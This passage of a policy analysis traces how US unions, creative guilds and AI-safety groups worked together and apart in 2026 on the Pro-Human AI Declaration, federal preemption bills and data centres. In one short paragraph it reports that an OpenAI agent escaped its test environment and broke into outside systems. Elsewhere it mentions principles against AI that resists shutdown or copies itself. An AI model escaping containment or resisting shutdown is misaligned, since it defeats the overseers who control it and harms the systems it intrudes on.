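The safety demands are the most specific, and some are stricter than anything California or New York has enacted. SB 1047 would have made developers test the largest models before release, while the declaration calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, if it is not obvious that people could control them. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 has only fines of up to $1 million. Another principle rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction.

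The declaration offers workers much less. Its principle on shared prosperity is one sentence long and doesn't specify whether the sharing should come through wages, taxes or something else. Another principle would require "democratic support" for decisions about how AI transforms work, but doesn't say whether that means a vote in Congress, a workplace ballot or something else. The most useful principle for employees is probably the one against using AI as a "liability shield", because a warehouse operator could not then blame its software for an unlawful dismissal. None of the 33 principles mentions unions, collective bargaining or surveillance at work.

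The declaration offers artists even less. People would gain the right to delete their personal data from training sets, but a published novel is not usually personal data, so the novelist would gain no say over its use. The principles do not cover copyright, licensing fees or digital replicas. They would deny AI legal personhood, which is consistent with the screenwriters' rule that an AI system cannot be a writer, but the writers had already won that rule in 2023.

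Family and faith groups did better. One principle would require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts and mental illness, as drug makers test medicines. Others deal with children's development, emotional manipulation and machines that pretend to be human. Conservative and progressive parents can support these principles equally. So can safety groups, which have long wanted tests before release, though for different dangers.

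The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the labour federation's technology arm, tried to fill the gaps with a supplementary statement, published beside the declaration on its website. The statement called for eight further policies, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on AI in the workplace, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research, and rejected the idea that adopting AI is inevitable. The supplement contains most of what a union or guild would negotiate over, but the declaration's other signatories did not have to endorse it.

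### Which organisations signed, and which people

Hardin lists the Tech Institute, the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen as organisations that support the declaration. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed it as individuals, as did Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Two members of SAG-AFTRA's local board in Los Angeles also signed personally, but SAG-AFTRA's own endorsement matters more because it commits an organisation with staff and lobbyists. The AFL-CIO's member unions decide their own policies, so the Tech Institute's endorsement does not bind them.

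No writers' guild appears to have signed the declaration. The Verge's report, as copied in *Pro human ai declaration fli*, names a "Screen Writers Guild" among the labour supporters, but the list of signatories has no such organisation, and American screenwriters have belonged to the Writers Guild since the 1950s. The reporter may have meant the Screen Actors Guild, the "SAG" in SAG-AFTRA, which signed.

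The website's totals have since grown to 908 people and 313 organisations. The people include the institute's staff, members of PauseAI, engineers at Google and Meta, and a child in seventh grade. One Brazilian professor appears at least three times, so the number of people is approximate. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, also signed, although the organisers had kept the industry out of the drafting.

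He could do so partly because signing requires so little. In the version published as a document, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The Tech Institute used the same phrase, then affirmed the five themes by name without addressing the individual principles under them. Its support is therefore poor evidence that American labour wants a ban on superintelligence.

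### Whether the declaration is too broad

Tegmark argued that the coalition's breadth was itself an achievement, because people across the political spectrum could endorse its clear alternative to the companies' plans. He also appealed to workers, telling reporters that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". A union leader who accepts that has a direct interest in the ban, the safety groups' main demand. But employers can cut many jobs with systems far short of superintelligence, which the ban would not cover.

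The fight over the moratorium on state laws is the best argument for a broad alliance, because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, could not dismiss all the critics of her compromise as supporters of the other party. The declaration's list of shared aims might help such groups find one another sooner next time, and it may also have eased the quarrels of 2023. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed the declaration, although she had argued in 2023 that the corporations controlling AI were a greater danger than machines escaping control.

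Polling also supported the institute's position. In its survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, 80 per cent chose human control with strong oversight, while 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The pollsters showed people pairs of opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). This is a weak test of the coalition's programme, because few people will choose less human control when no drawback is mentioned. The question does not show whether they would accept slower medical research or more expensive services in exchange for that control.

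The declaration had to be vague for everyone to sign it, and the vagueness soon showed. It has no principle on whether federal law should override state law, so SAG-AFTRA could welcome the White House's March framework without breaking any commitment to its partners.

Some of those partners disagree on nearly everything else. The AFL-CIO and the AFT both backed Kamala Harris in 2024, while Bannon campaigned for Trump's return. Such differences need not ruin an alliance on a single subject, and the unions and Bannon had already opposed the moratorium. An alliance is harder to maintain when one partner works with another's adversary. On 9 March, five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. In 2023 DeSantis had signed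 a law that stopped most of the state's public-sector unions, including the teachers', from collecting dues through payroll. The AFT's Florida members therefore had reason to object to the partnership, though nothing suggests that the union did.

The institute also had a great deal of control over the text. It convened the meeting, owns the copyright and was the only signatory of the preamble in the document version, which repeats Aguirre's phrase "race to replace". The website prints the same preamble without the institute's name, so a reader there could easily suppose that the Tech Institute had written or approved the line about an "influential fringe" that wants to replace humanity. However, Weingarten helped with the drafting, and the institute published labour's supplementary demands on its own website when it could have left them out. The unions had some influence, but they used it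 mostly to add separate demands alongside the text.

### What the signatories did next

The institute's largest known expense that spring was its own advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which it began in February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign calls for federal and state AI safety rules. It may have helped the institute's allies by making AI a bigger issue for voters, but there is no report that unions planned it or shared the money.

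Ekō, an online petition organisation, took up the declaration and set out to collect a million signatures to deliver to policymakers and company executives. *Pro Human Declaration*, its petition page, puts most of the blame on "tech billionaires" such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. This argument is more populist than the institute's usual one. It is also slightly awkward, because Musk's foundation was once the institute's largest listed donor.

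The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed in April that the new allies did not have to share the safety groups' worst fears. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the paper that no other issue had people as different as Bannon and Nader "fighting for the same thing". In May the institute supported the unions in turn, joining the AFL-CIO, its Tech Institute and the AFT in signing a letter that asked Congress to protect workers. The Economic Policy Institute published the letter. No safety group had appeared among the supporters of California's SB 7 the year before.

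## Congress and the election campaign in 2026

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute joined a letter asking Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI by their employers. In June two members of the House of Representatives proposed a different law, which would require audits of the largest AI developers and impose a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Unions and safety groups opposed the ban, but safety groups liked other parts of the bill, and some praised a revised version in July. In September safety groups and their allies wrote to the Senate about catastrophic risk. No union or creative-sector body signed that letter, although the president of the teachers' union warned about rogue AI that month.

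### What labour wanted from Congress

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025 and called it the labour movement's first comprehensive agenda on the technology. The initiative combined principles with a national programme to educate and mobilise workers. The federation linked it to a task force of state labour leaders it had set up that summer to lobby for AI laws.

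ADMIN Magazine's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI* lists eight AFL-CIO principles for AI. The first two are stronger bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. The others concern copyright, training, workers' part in AI research, transparency, government purchasing, and civil rights and democracy. Copyright is probably included because performers' and writers' unions belong to the federation. The federation's Tech Institute later published eight very similar policies alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

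Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation and co-chairs the task force, said at the launch that unregulated AI was "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA had told senators almost the same thing in 2023. However, none of the eight principles would require a developer to test a dangerous model before releasing it. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes safety mainly as something employers and public agencies owe to the people who work with the technology.

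Without a federal law, unions relied on contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that the Culinary Workers Union had made casinos promise advance notice of new technology. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, told Bloomberg Government that this meant proceeding "contract by contract, court by court", when only about a tenth of American workers belong to a union. Safety groups don't have this option, because they have no contracts with AI developers and cannot strike. Both groups therefore needed legislation, though unions could more easily wait for it.

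The workers' letter set out what unions wanted from that legislation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, led it with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. The signatories asked for rules on surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, and insisted that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

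The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) cites polling in which 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules for AI security. This is weak support for a law about work, because a voter can want secure AI systems without having a view on software that schedules shifts. But it was a useful argument for a coalition whose members meant different things by "safety".

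Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) were among the 40 organisations that delivered the letter. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed it later. Signing required little of the three safety groups. ARI had already shown some interest in labour's case in December 2025 by publishing a letter on its website about the harm that a federal ban on state laws would do to workers (*Labor Letter Oppose AI Preemption in the NDAA*, 2025).

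### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, joined by two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The draft's rules would have been compulsory, and the White House had been sceptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

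The draft borrowed much of its approach to frontier models from California's SB 53. It had the same revenue threshold for its main duties, the same deadlines for reporting incidents and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, it would have required developers to publish their safety plans and risk assessments.

The draft was much stronger than SB 53 in two respects. It required independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from their bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. They would check whether a developer was following its own plan and whether the plan was good enough. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the audits would take place twice a year.

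The draft also allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

In exchange, the draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have enforced general laws and laws about how people use AI. Trahan's office said the ban would override AB 2013, the California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of a law on watermarks. It also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

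The groups stood to gain and lose different things. Safety groups would have given up three state laws in return for a federal law with audits and larger fines. Performers, authors and music publishers would have lost the training-data law they had supported in 2024. Unions would probably have kept state laws like California's later SB 947, because a rule against dismissing a worker on the basis of a computer's output governs the employer's use of AI.

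But unions would have gained little from the draft's long section on the workforce. It required employers to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and to estimate the share of jobs lost because of it. Most of the section provided for surveys, forecasts, training grants and studies, including a study of how the government might help workers displaced by AI. The draft created no right to bargain over AI and set no limits on surveillance at work.

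### Why unions and safety groups opposed it

Weingarten and Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, answered the draft with a "Hard no". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called it a giveaway to the AI industry that put corporate interests before workers' rights, civil rights and children's safety, and said it gave "free rein to a handful of billionaires". They did not mention the draft's compulsory audits and daily fines, which are hard to reconcile with that last charge.

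They may have doubted that anyone would enforce those duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains that state attorneys general could have sued companies, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The unions behind the workers' letter had just accused the Trump administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs". If the unions were right, the administration might have frozen a state's case and then settled on easy terms. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper".

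The safety groups opposed the preemption clause but wanted to keep other parts of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and defended the licensed auditors. He thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", which left room for agreement on a federal law. Weingarten and Nelson instead asked Congress to reject the draft and start on "real regulation".

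In the week that Trahan published the draft, ARI began an advertising campaign in her home state against a ban on state AI laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. The workers' letter, which ARI had signed, made a similar argument.

Demand Progress gathered the broadest opposition in a letter of 18 June. The signatories argued that an AI model's development and use are not as separate as the draft assumed. If a state banned companies from offering chatbots that help people make biological weapons, a company would comply mainly by training its model to refuse. It could then argue in court that the state was regulating the model's development, which the federal law would forbid.

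Even if the company was likely to lose, a state attorney general with a small budget might decide that the case was not worth years of litigation. LawAI had found a similar danger in the Cruz-Blackburn compromise of 2025. The argument is convincing for rules about what a model may do, but less so for California's AB 1836, which Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) also listed among the laws at stake. That law deals with people who use a replica of a dead performer without permission, and the draft expressly exempted laws about use.

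The signatories included four large unions, the Writers Guild of America West, voice actors and several musicians' organisations. The Alliance for Secure AI also signed, but the AFL-CIO, ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not. ARI was already advertising against preemption, and Weingarten and Nelson said they were echoing the AFL-CIO's own statement, so not signing does not imply support for the draft. The list is also imperfect, as it includes the Minnesota House of Representatives and State Senate, presumably because individual legislators signed.

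SAG-AFTRA, which had signed Demand Progress' letter in November 2025, did not sign this time. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing on the NO FAKES Act that month, and the union may not have wanted a quarrel with members of Congress who favoured preemption. That is a guess, and the union could instead have been busy with its contract vote.

The coalition again had help from people who disagreed with it on many other issues. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, which represents technology companies, complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full draft in that form.

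### The revised bill of July

A security incident made the subject more urgent. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had built from the draft's provisions on the Commerce Department.

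| Matter | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Laws specifically about developing AI models | New duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Dangerous models | No power to keep one off the market | Government can halt deployment |
| Whistleblowers | Protection against retaliation, with double back pay | No route for reporting violations |
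| Jobs | Layoff notices, forecasts and studies | Not part of the bill |

The narrower ban put fewer of the partners' laws at risk. It would probably have spared AB 2013, because that law concerns training data, not catastrophic risk. But the draft no longer included the whistleblower clause or the workforce section, the parts closest to ordinary labour law.

Safety specialists liked the new version much better than the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote the analysis that helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better", though he said important problems remained. Public Knowledge, which had objected to the NO FAKES Act, went from opposing the bill to supporting it once the sponsors had narrowed the ban (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the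 best proposal (so far)"*).

*What They're Saying*, a list of praise for the bill compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes none from a union or a creative-sector organisation. This does not prove that unions opposed the bill, since a sponsor's list of praise leaves out undecided people as well as critics. But Trahan was presenting her supporters as a "broad coalition", and after the unions' reaction in June she would have had good reason to include praise from a union.

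In some respects the bill resembled a separate deal with safety groups, offering them audits, incident reports and a government power to stop a release, while offering workers almost nothing. The safety groups still raised objections. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the ban on state rules would begin at once, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. He also criticised the lack of an end date and the rule letting developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a risky model outweighed the danger. ARI could have welcomed the bill, but it continued to defend the states' powers, which unions also wanted.

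Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported on 28 July that a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also petitioned for regulation. It is unclear whether any union was involved. AI company employees had written in support of SB 1047 in 2024. Unions and these employees would have a common interest in the whistleblower protection missing from the FRONTIER Act.

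Unions meanwhile supported bills closer to their own concerns. In July the AFT backed the People-First Chatbot Act, which would let people sue over harm from chatbots. CFA (2026), a federation of consumer groups, listed the conservative Institute for Family Studies among the bill's other supporters. The AFT and the institute had both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, and the bill addresses one of the declaration's themes.

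The AFT and the Teamsters also praised Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026), supporters describe a tax on technology companies that would pay for job training and better support for people who lose their jobs. Kelly's bill addressed the question that the June draft had only proposed to study.

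None of this had produced a law by the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### The Senate letter of 16 September

The Senate was working on its own framework for AI. In a letter to its leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations and five individuals said that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could build on. One of the individuals was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026.

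The table compares this letter with the workers' letter of the spring and the June letter against the Great American AI Act.

| Signatories | Workers' letter | June letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General unions | AFL-CIO, AFT, SEIU, CWA, AFSCME, UFCW and others | AFT, SEIU, CWA, AFSCME and others | None |
| Creative-sector bodies | Writers Guild of America West, National Association of Voice Actors | The same two, Songwriters Guild of America, Society of Composers & Lyricists and others | None |
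| AI-safety groups | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Alliance for Secure AI | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Secure AI Project and others |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Four organisations signed both the workers' letter and the September letter: ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. Only Public Citizen signed all three letters. It is a consumer group with neither union members nor a special concern with rogue AI, which may have made it easier for it to work with both unions and AI-safety groups. TechEquity Action was in a similar position in California in 2025.

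In California, unions had endorsed the safety groups' bills and got nothing visible in return. In 2026, three safety groups supported the unions' letter, but no union signed the one from the safety groups. It is unclear whether anyone invited the unions to sign, and the signatories' requests give some reason to doubt it. Besides their main demands, the signatories listed whistleblower protection and chatbot rules for children as subjects that deserved attention, but they did not mention jobs or management by software. If they had been seeking the AFL-CIO's signature, they would probably have added at least a sentence about work.

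A safety group with a small staff can approve a letter in an afternoon, but a union federation can take longer because it has to consider affiliates with different interests, including construction unions that want to build data centres.

Disagreement is the least likely explanation in the AFT's case. On 24 September, eight days after the letter, VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reported that Weingarten, whose union has 1.8 million members, was calling on policymakers to put AI safety first. She said that warnings of rogue agents that could dominate or even extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". The signatories of the extinction statement had talked the same way in 2023, and critics who cared about workers had objected to it.

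Weingarten was not speaking for other unions. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Shuler was talking about what employers might do with the technology, and described the labour movement as "anti-greed", not against technology. Weingarten also kept her union's other demands. In her endorsement of Kelly's jobs bill, published the same day as VitalLaw's report, she described innovation and safety as "two sides of the same coin".

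### The midterm elections

Shuler told Semafor after the AFL-CIO's convention in June that she wanted AI to be "a key driver" in the coming elections. She was wary of a proposal, backed by some on the left and right, for AI companies to give the government shares, with the returns spread among the public. That proposal would compensate people for AI's effects on their work, but the federation wanted workers to have a say in those effects.

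According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), the federation did not invite possible presidential candidates to the convention because it wanted to avoid making the event too political, but union leaders still criticised both parties' plans for AI. At an earlier press conference on California's new workplace bill, Shuler and other leaders had said that anyone who wanted working people's support would have to back sensible limits on AI (AFL-CIO). Newsom's decisions that September suggest that ambitious politicians took this demand into account.

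*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports a similar threat from Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter with the unions. The group wrote to candidates, warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. An advocacy group without a union's members and endorsements needs a great deal of money or strong allies to make such a warning effective.

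Some candidates found that voters raised AI first. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) wrote that he had planned to avoid AI for the first few months of his campaign for Congress and concentrate on the cost of living, but in his first week people asked him about it at every event. He compared preemption to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many unions blame for lost factory jobs. One candidate's account does not measure public opinion as a poll would, but his comparison shows how preemption, once a subject for lawyers, could become a question about jobs.

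In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. This demand went well beyond those in the three letters Public Citizen had signed that year.

The Democrats will have a majority in the new House. On 19 November, soon after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the revised bill would turn the ban on new state duties into "floor preemption", which would leave in force any state law that protects people more than the federal one. The signatories of all three letters had asked for a floor. Technology companies had wanted a single national rulebook, but with a floor they would still face stricter laws in some states.

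Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. If the change survives, unions and safety groups will no longer have to defend state laws from this bill, the cause that had most often brought them together. They will then have to decide what to ask for instead. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, contained the audits that safety groups wanted but not the workplace protections that unions wanted.

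## Data centres and union partnerships with AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Unions and safety groups could defend state AI laws together without agreeing about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. Unions found the subject harder to avoid among themselves. Construction unions want the work of building data centres, while other unions fear what AI will do to their members' jobs. Two large labour organisations made agreements with AI companies, one to build data centres and the other to train teachers. In November and December 2026, Congress passed a bill to speed up energy projects and data centres. The AFL-CIO supported it, and unions of flight attendants, nurses and dockworkers opposed it.

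### Construction jobs now, other people's jobs later

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private spending on American non-residential construction other than data centres fell by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and came to more than $133 billion over two years.

Construction jobs end when the building is finished, so construction unions need a steady supply of new projects, and even a short halt would cost their members wages. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, an Associated Press report, Levy (2026) collected figures on how much the unions now depend on data-centre work.

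| Union body | Figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades council, Columbus and central Ohio | At least 40% of members' hours go to data centres | A senior official's estimate |
| Electricians' union IBEW, Local 26, Washington area | At least 50% of members' hours | The local's spokesperson |
| Boilermakers Local 154, south-western Pennsylvania | Over 200 new apprentices, after four years with none | A union official |
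| Plumbers and Pipefitters, national | Members work on over 90% of data-centre projects | The union's internal survey |

The plumbers' 90 per cent figure counts sites, including those where most workers are not union members. The Associated General Contractors of America, which represents construction companies, estimates that roughly a third of the people building data centres belong to a union, and the two figures can both be right. The boilermakers gain mainly from the power plants that data centres need. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), attributed a record number of members and apprentices in 2025 partly to the Biden administration's subsidies for factories and power grids.

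Most of the jobs will be temporary. OpenAI expects its Stargate site in Michigan to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs but only 450 permanent jobs on the site. It also predicts 2,500 jobs elsewhere in the area or among suppliers, though these will be harder to check.

Construction unions can fill a council chamber with supporters of a data centre much more easily than an office workers' union can fill it with opponents, because most people who may lose work to AI do not live near it. An office clerk may not lose her job for years and cannot tell which building houses the software that would replace her, whereas an electrician knows which site he is paid to work on.

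### The building trades' agreements with OpenAI

NABTU, an alliance of 14 unions with more than three million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI on 11 March 2026. According to NABTU (2026), the two would expand apprenticeships and work together on labour standards, safety, policy and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). OpenAI also promised to support TradesFutures, a non-profit that prepares people for union apprenticeships, though the announcement gave no sum. The money probably mattered less to the unions than the construction work, since they and their contractors already spend $2.5 billion a year on training.

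On 20 April the unions announced a labour agreement for the Michigan site, a campus for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. Members of all 14 NABTU unions will build it under a standing national contract, according to *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). The president of Related Companies, whose subsidiary is developing the site, said that Michigan's skilled union workforce was "a huge factor" in choosing it. A day later, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reported that Microsoft and NABTU would offer construction workers free courses on AI.

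OpenAI needed the unions because its plans depend on finding enough skilled builders, as Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) pointed out. AI companies also gained political allies. Levy reports that unions worked against three state proposals:

- a moratorium on data centres in Maine, which the governor later vetoed
- rules in Illinois that would have made data centres supply their own energy
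- an end to Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres.

Critics object to how the unions use this influence. A resident of Joliet, Illinois, told the city council that union members had "bullied a lot of people" on their way into a meeting. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her data-centre rules because unions were backing a bill she considered weaker.

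Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, thinks communities should ask the companies for better plans or money for schools instead of refusing data centres outright. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, argued that a union boycott would be futile because "the data centers would still be getting built". His own survey weakens that argument, because if his members work on more than nine in ten projects, they could delay many of them. But builders would look for non-union pipefitters, and his members would lose wages without any guarantee that fewer data centres opened.

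The building trades have long wanted large projects, so OpenAI did not have to change the unions' minds, and the partnership gave them more of the work. Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) recalls that construction unions fought for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which Barack Obama and Joe Biden both opposed. In 2019 the AFL-CIO also told the sponsors of the Green New Deal, a climate plan, that its promises were unrealistic.

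### The teachers' academy

In July 2025, the teachers' union AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City affiliate, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy offers union members free training and aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years, which AFT says is about a tenth of the country's teachers.

CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI* reports that Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million over five years and Anthropic $500,000 in the first year. These add up to the announced budget of $23 million, or less than $60 for each educator the academy hopes to train. OpenAI is providing $2 million of its share in kind, as engineering help, computing access and technical advice.

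Randi Weingarten, the union's president, defended the partnership in an email to supporters. She wrote that AI was already in schools, so teachers should shape how schools used it before somebody else decided for them. She also mentioned the Trump administration's hostility to public education and its attempt to block AI regulation, and said that "no one is going to help us but us" (AFT).

Some of her own members objected. That October, the governing council of the union's California affiliate adopted a critical resolution that put "partnerships" in quotation marks. CFT (2025) described Microsoft's money as part of a $4 billion campaign aimed at schools across the country. *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that the companies want to push AI into schools and eventually replace teachers, which would mean the union was helping them find customers for products that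 would compete with its members.

### Whether the money changed the union's position

On 27 May 2026 Weingarten called for limits that would hurt the academy's funders. She proposed banning AI tools for elementary school pupils and companion chatbots for under-16s, and taxing large technology companies to help pay for the disruption AI causes at work (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Delegates to the union's convention adopted the plan in July (Education Week, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*). In September she called for AI safety to come first.

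The partnership did not silence the union, but the evidence does not rule out a subtler influence. Weingarten could demand her strictest limits without giving up the partnership because they applied to children, while the academy trains adults. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed "in principle" to the union's standards, but that the union had not asked them about the tax. The day before her speech, the Newark school district publicised her visit to see elementary pupils use an AI chatbot, the kind of tool she proposed to ban in the speech.

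Weingarten said that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's curriculum. They were slower to accept its standards on safety and privacy, because they would have had to change their products. In her plan, she also called on the federal government to develop teacher training independently of AI companies, which comes close to admitting that the critics had identified a real problem with relying on the industry's money.

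The union might have asked for more without the $23 million, but its demands were also growing along with a wider backlash against screens in schools. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the AFT convention's resolution, objects to corporations taking the profits from AI while workers and students bear the costs. A union that depended heavily on those corporations would have had good reason to use milder language.

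### Senator Sanders's moratorium

In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought union leaders together to build support for a congressional moratorium on AI data centre construction while policymakers assessed the effects (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*). Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits, and he demanded a fair share for workers. Weingarten wanted human beings, not chatbots, in charge of society.

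None of the three leaders asked for construction to stop in the remarks Axios quoted. Mills Rodrigo writes that Weingarten appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled his moratorium bill, but said over the summer that her union did not support a national moratorium. Appearing with Sanders let the leaders condemn the companies without offending the building trades. Signing a broad declaration similarly lets an organisation show general support for a demand it might not vote for.

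The disagreement became public in the newspapers. In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that people should support data centres if they wanted to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* in September. According to Mills Rodrigo's summary, Turner wanted all of labour to unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible.

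Slaiman conflates keeping services such as online banking running with building data centres at today's pace. People banked online long before the current boom, so those services do not depend on building this fast. Under Turner's proposal, electricians would give up good wages to protect office workers' jobs, but the AFL-CIO cannot order its member unions to accept this.

The federation's leaders therefore avoided siding with the seven in ten Americans who oppose an AI data centre in their area. Mills Rodrigo cites one of the federation's resolutions as evidence of this reluctance and thinks labour missed a chance to turn local anger into a campaign against AI. But a resident who worries about noise, water or electricity bills may not object to AI if the company builds elsewhere.

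By October some building trades unions had joined businesses in a coalition for what they called "common-sense" regulation of data centres, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. But in the November elections, local initiatives against data centres succeeded. Voters were deciding what companies could build near them, so the results are better evidence of opposition to local projects than of support for a national halt.

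### The permitting bill of November and December 2026

Unions had to take sides on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September to speed up federal approval of pipelines, power plants, transmission lines and other large projects. *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026) explains that hearings and studies under the 1970 National Environmental Policy Act can delay big energy projects by four years or more. The bill shortens those reviews, gives opponents less time to go to court, and makes it harder for later administrations to withdraw permits.

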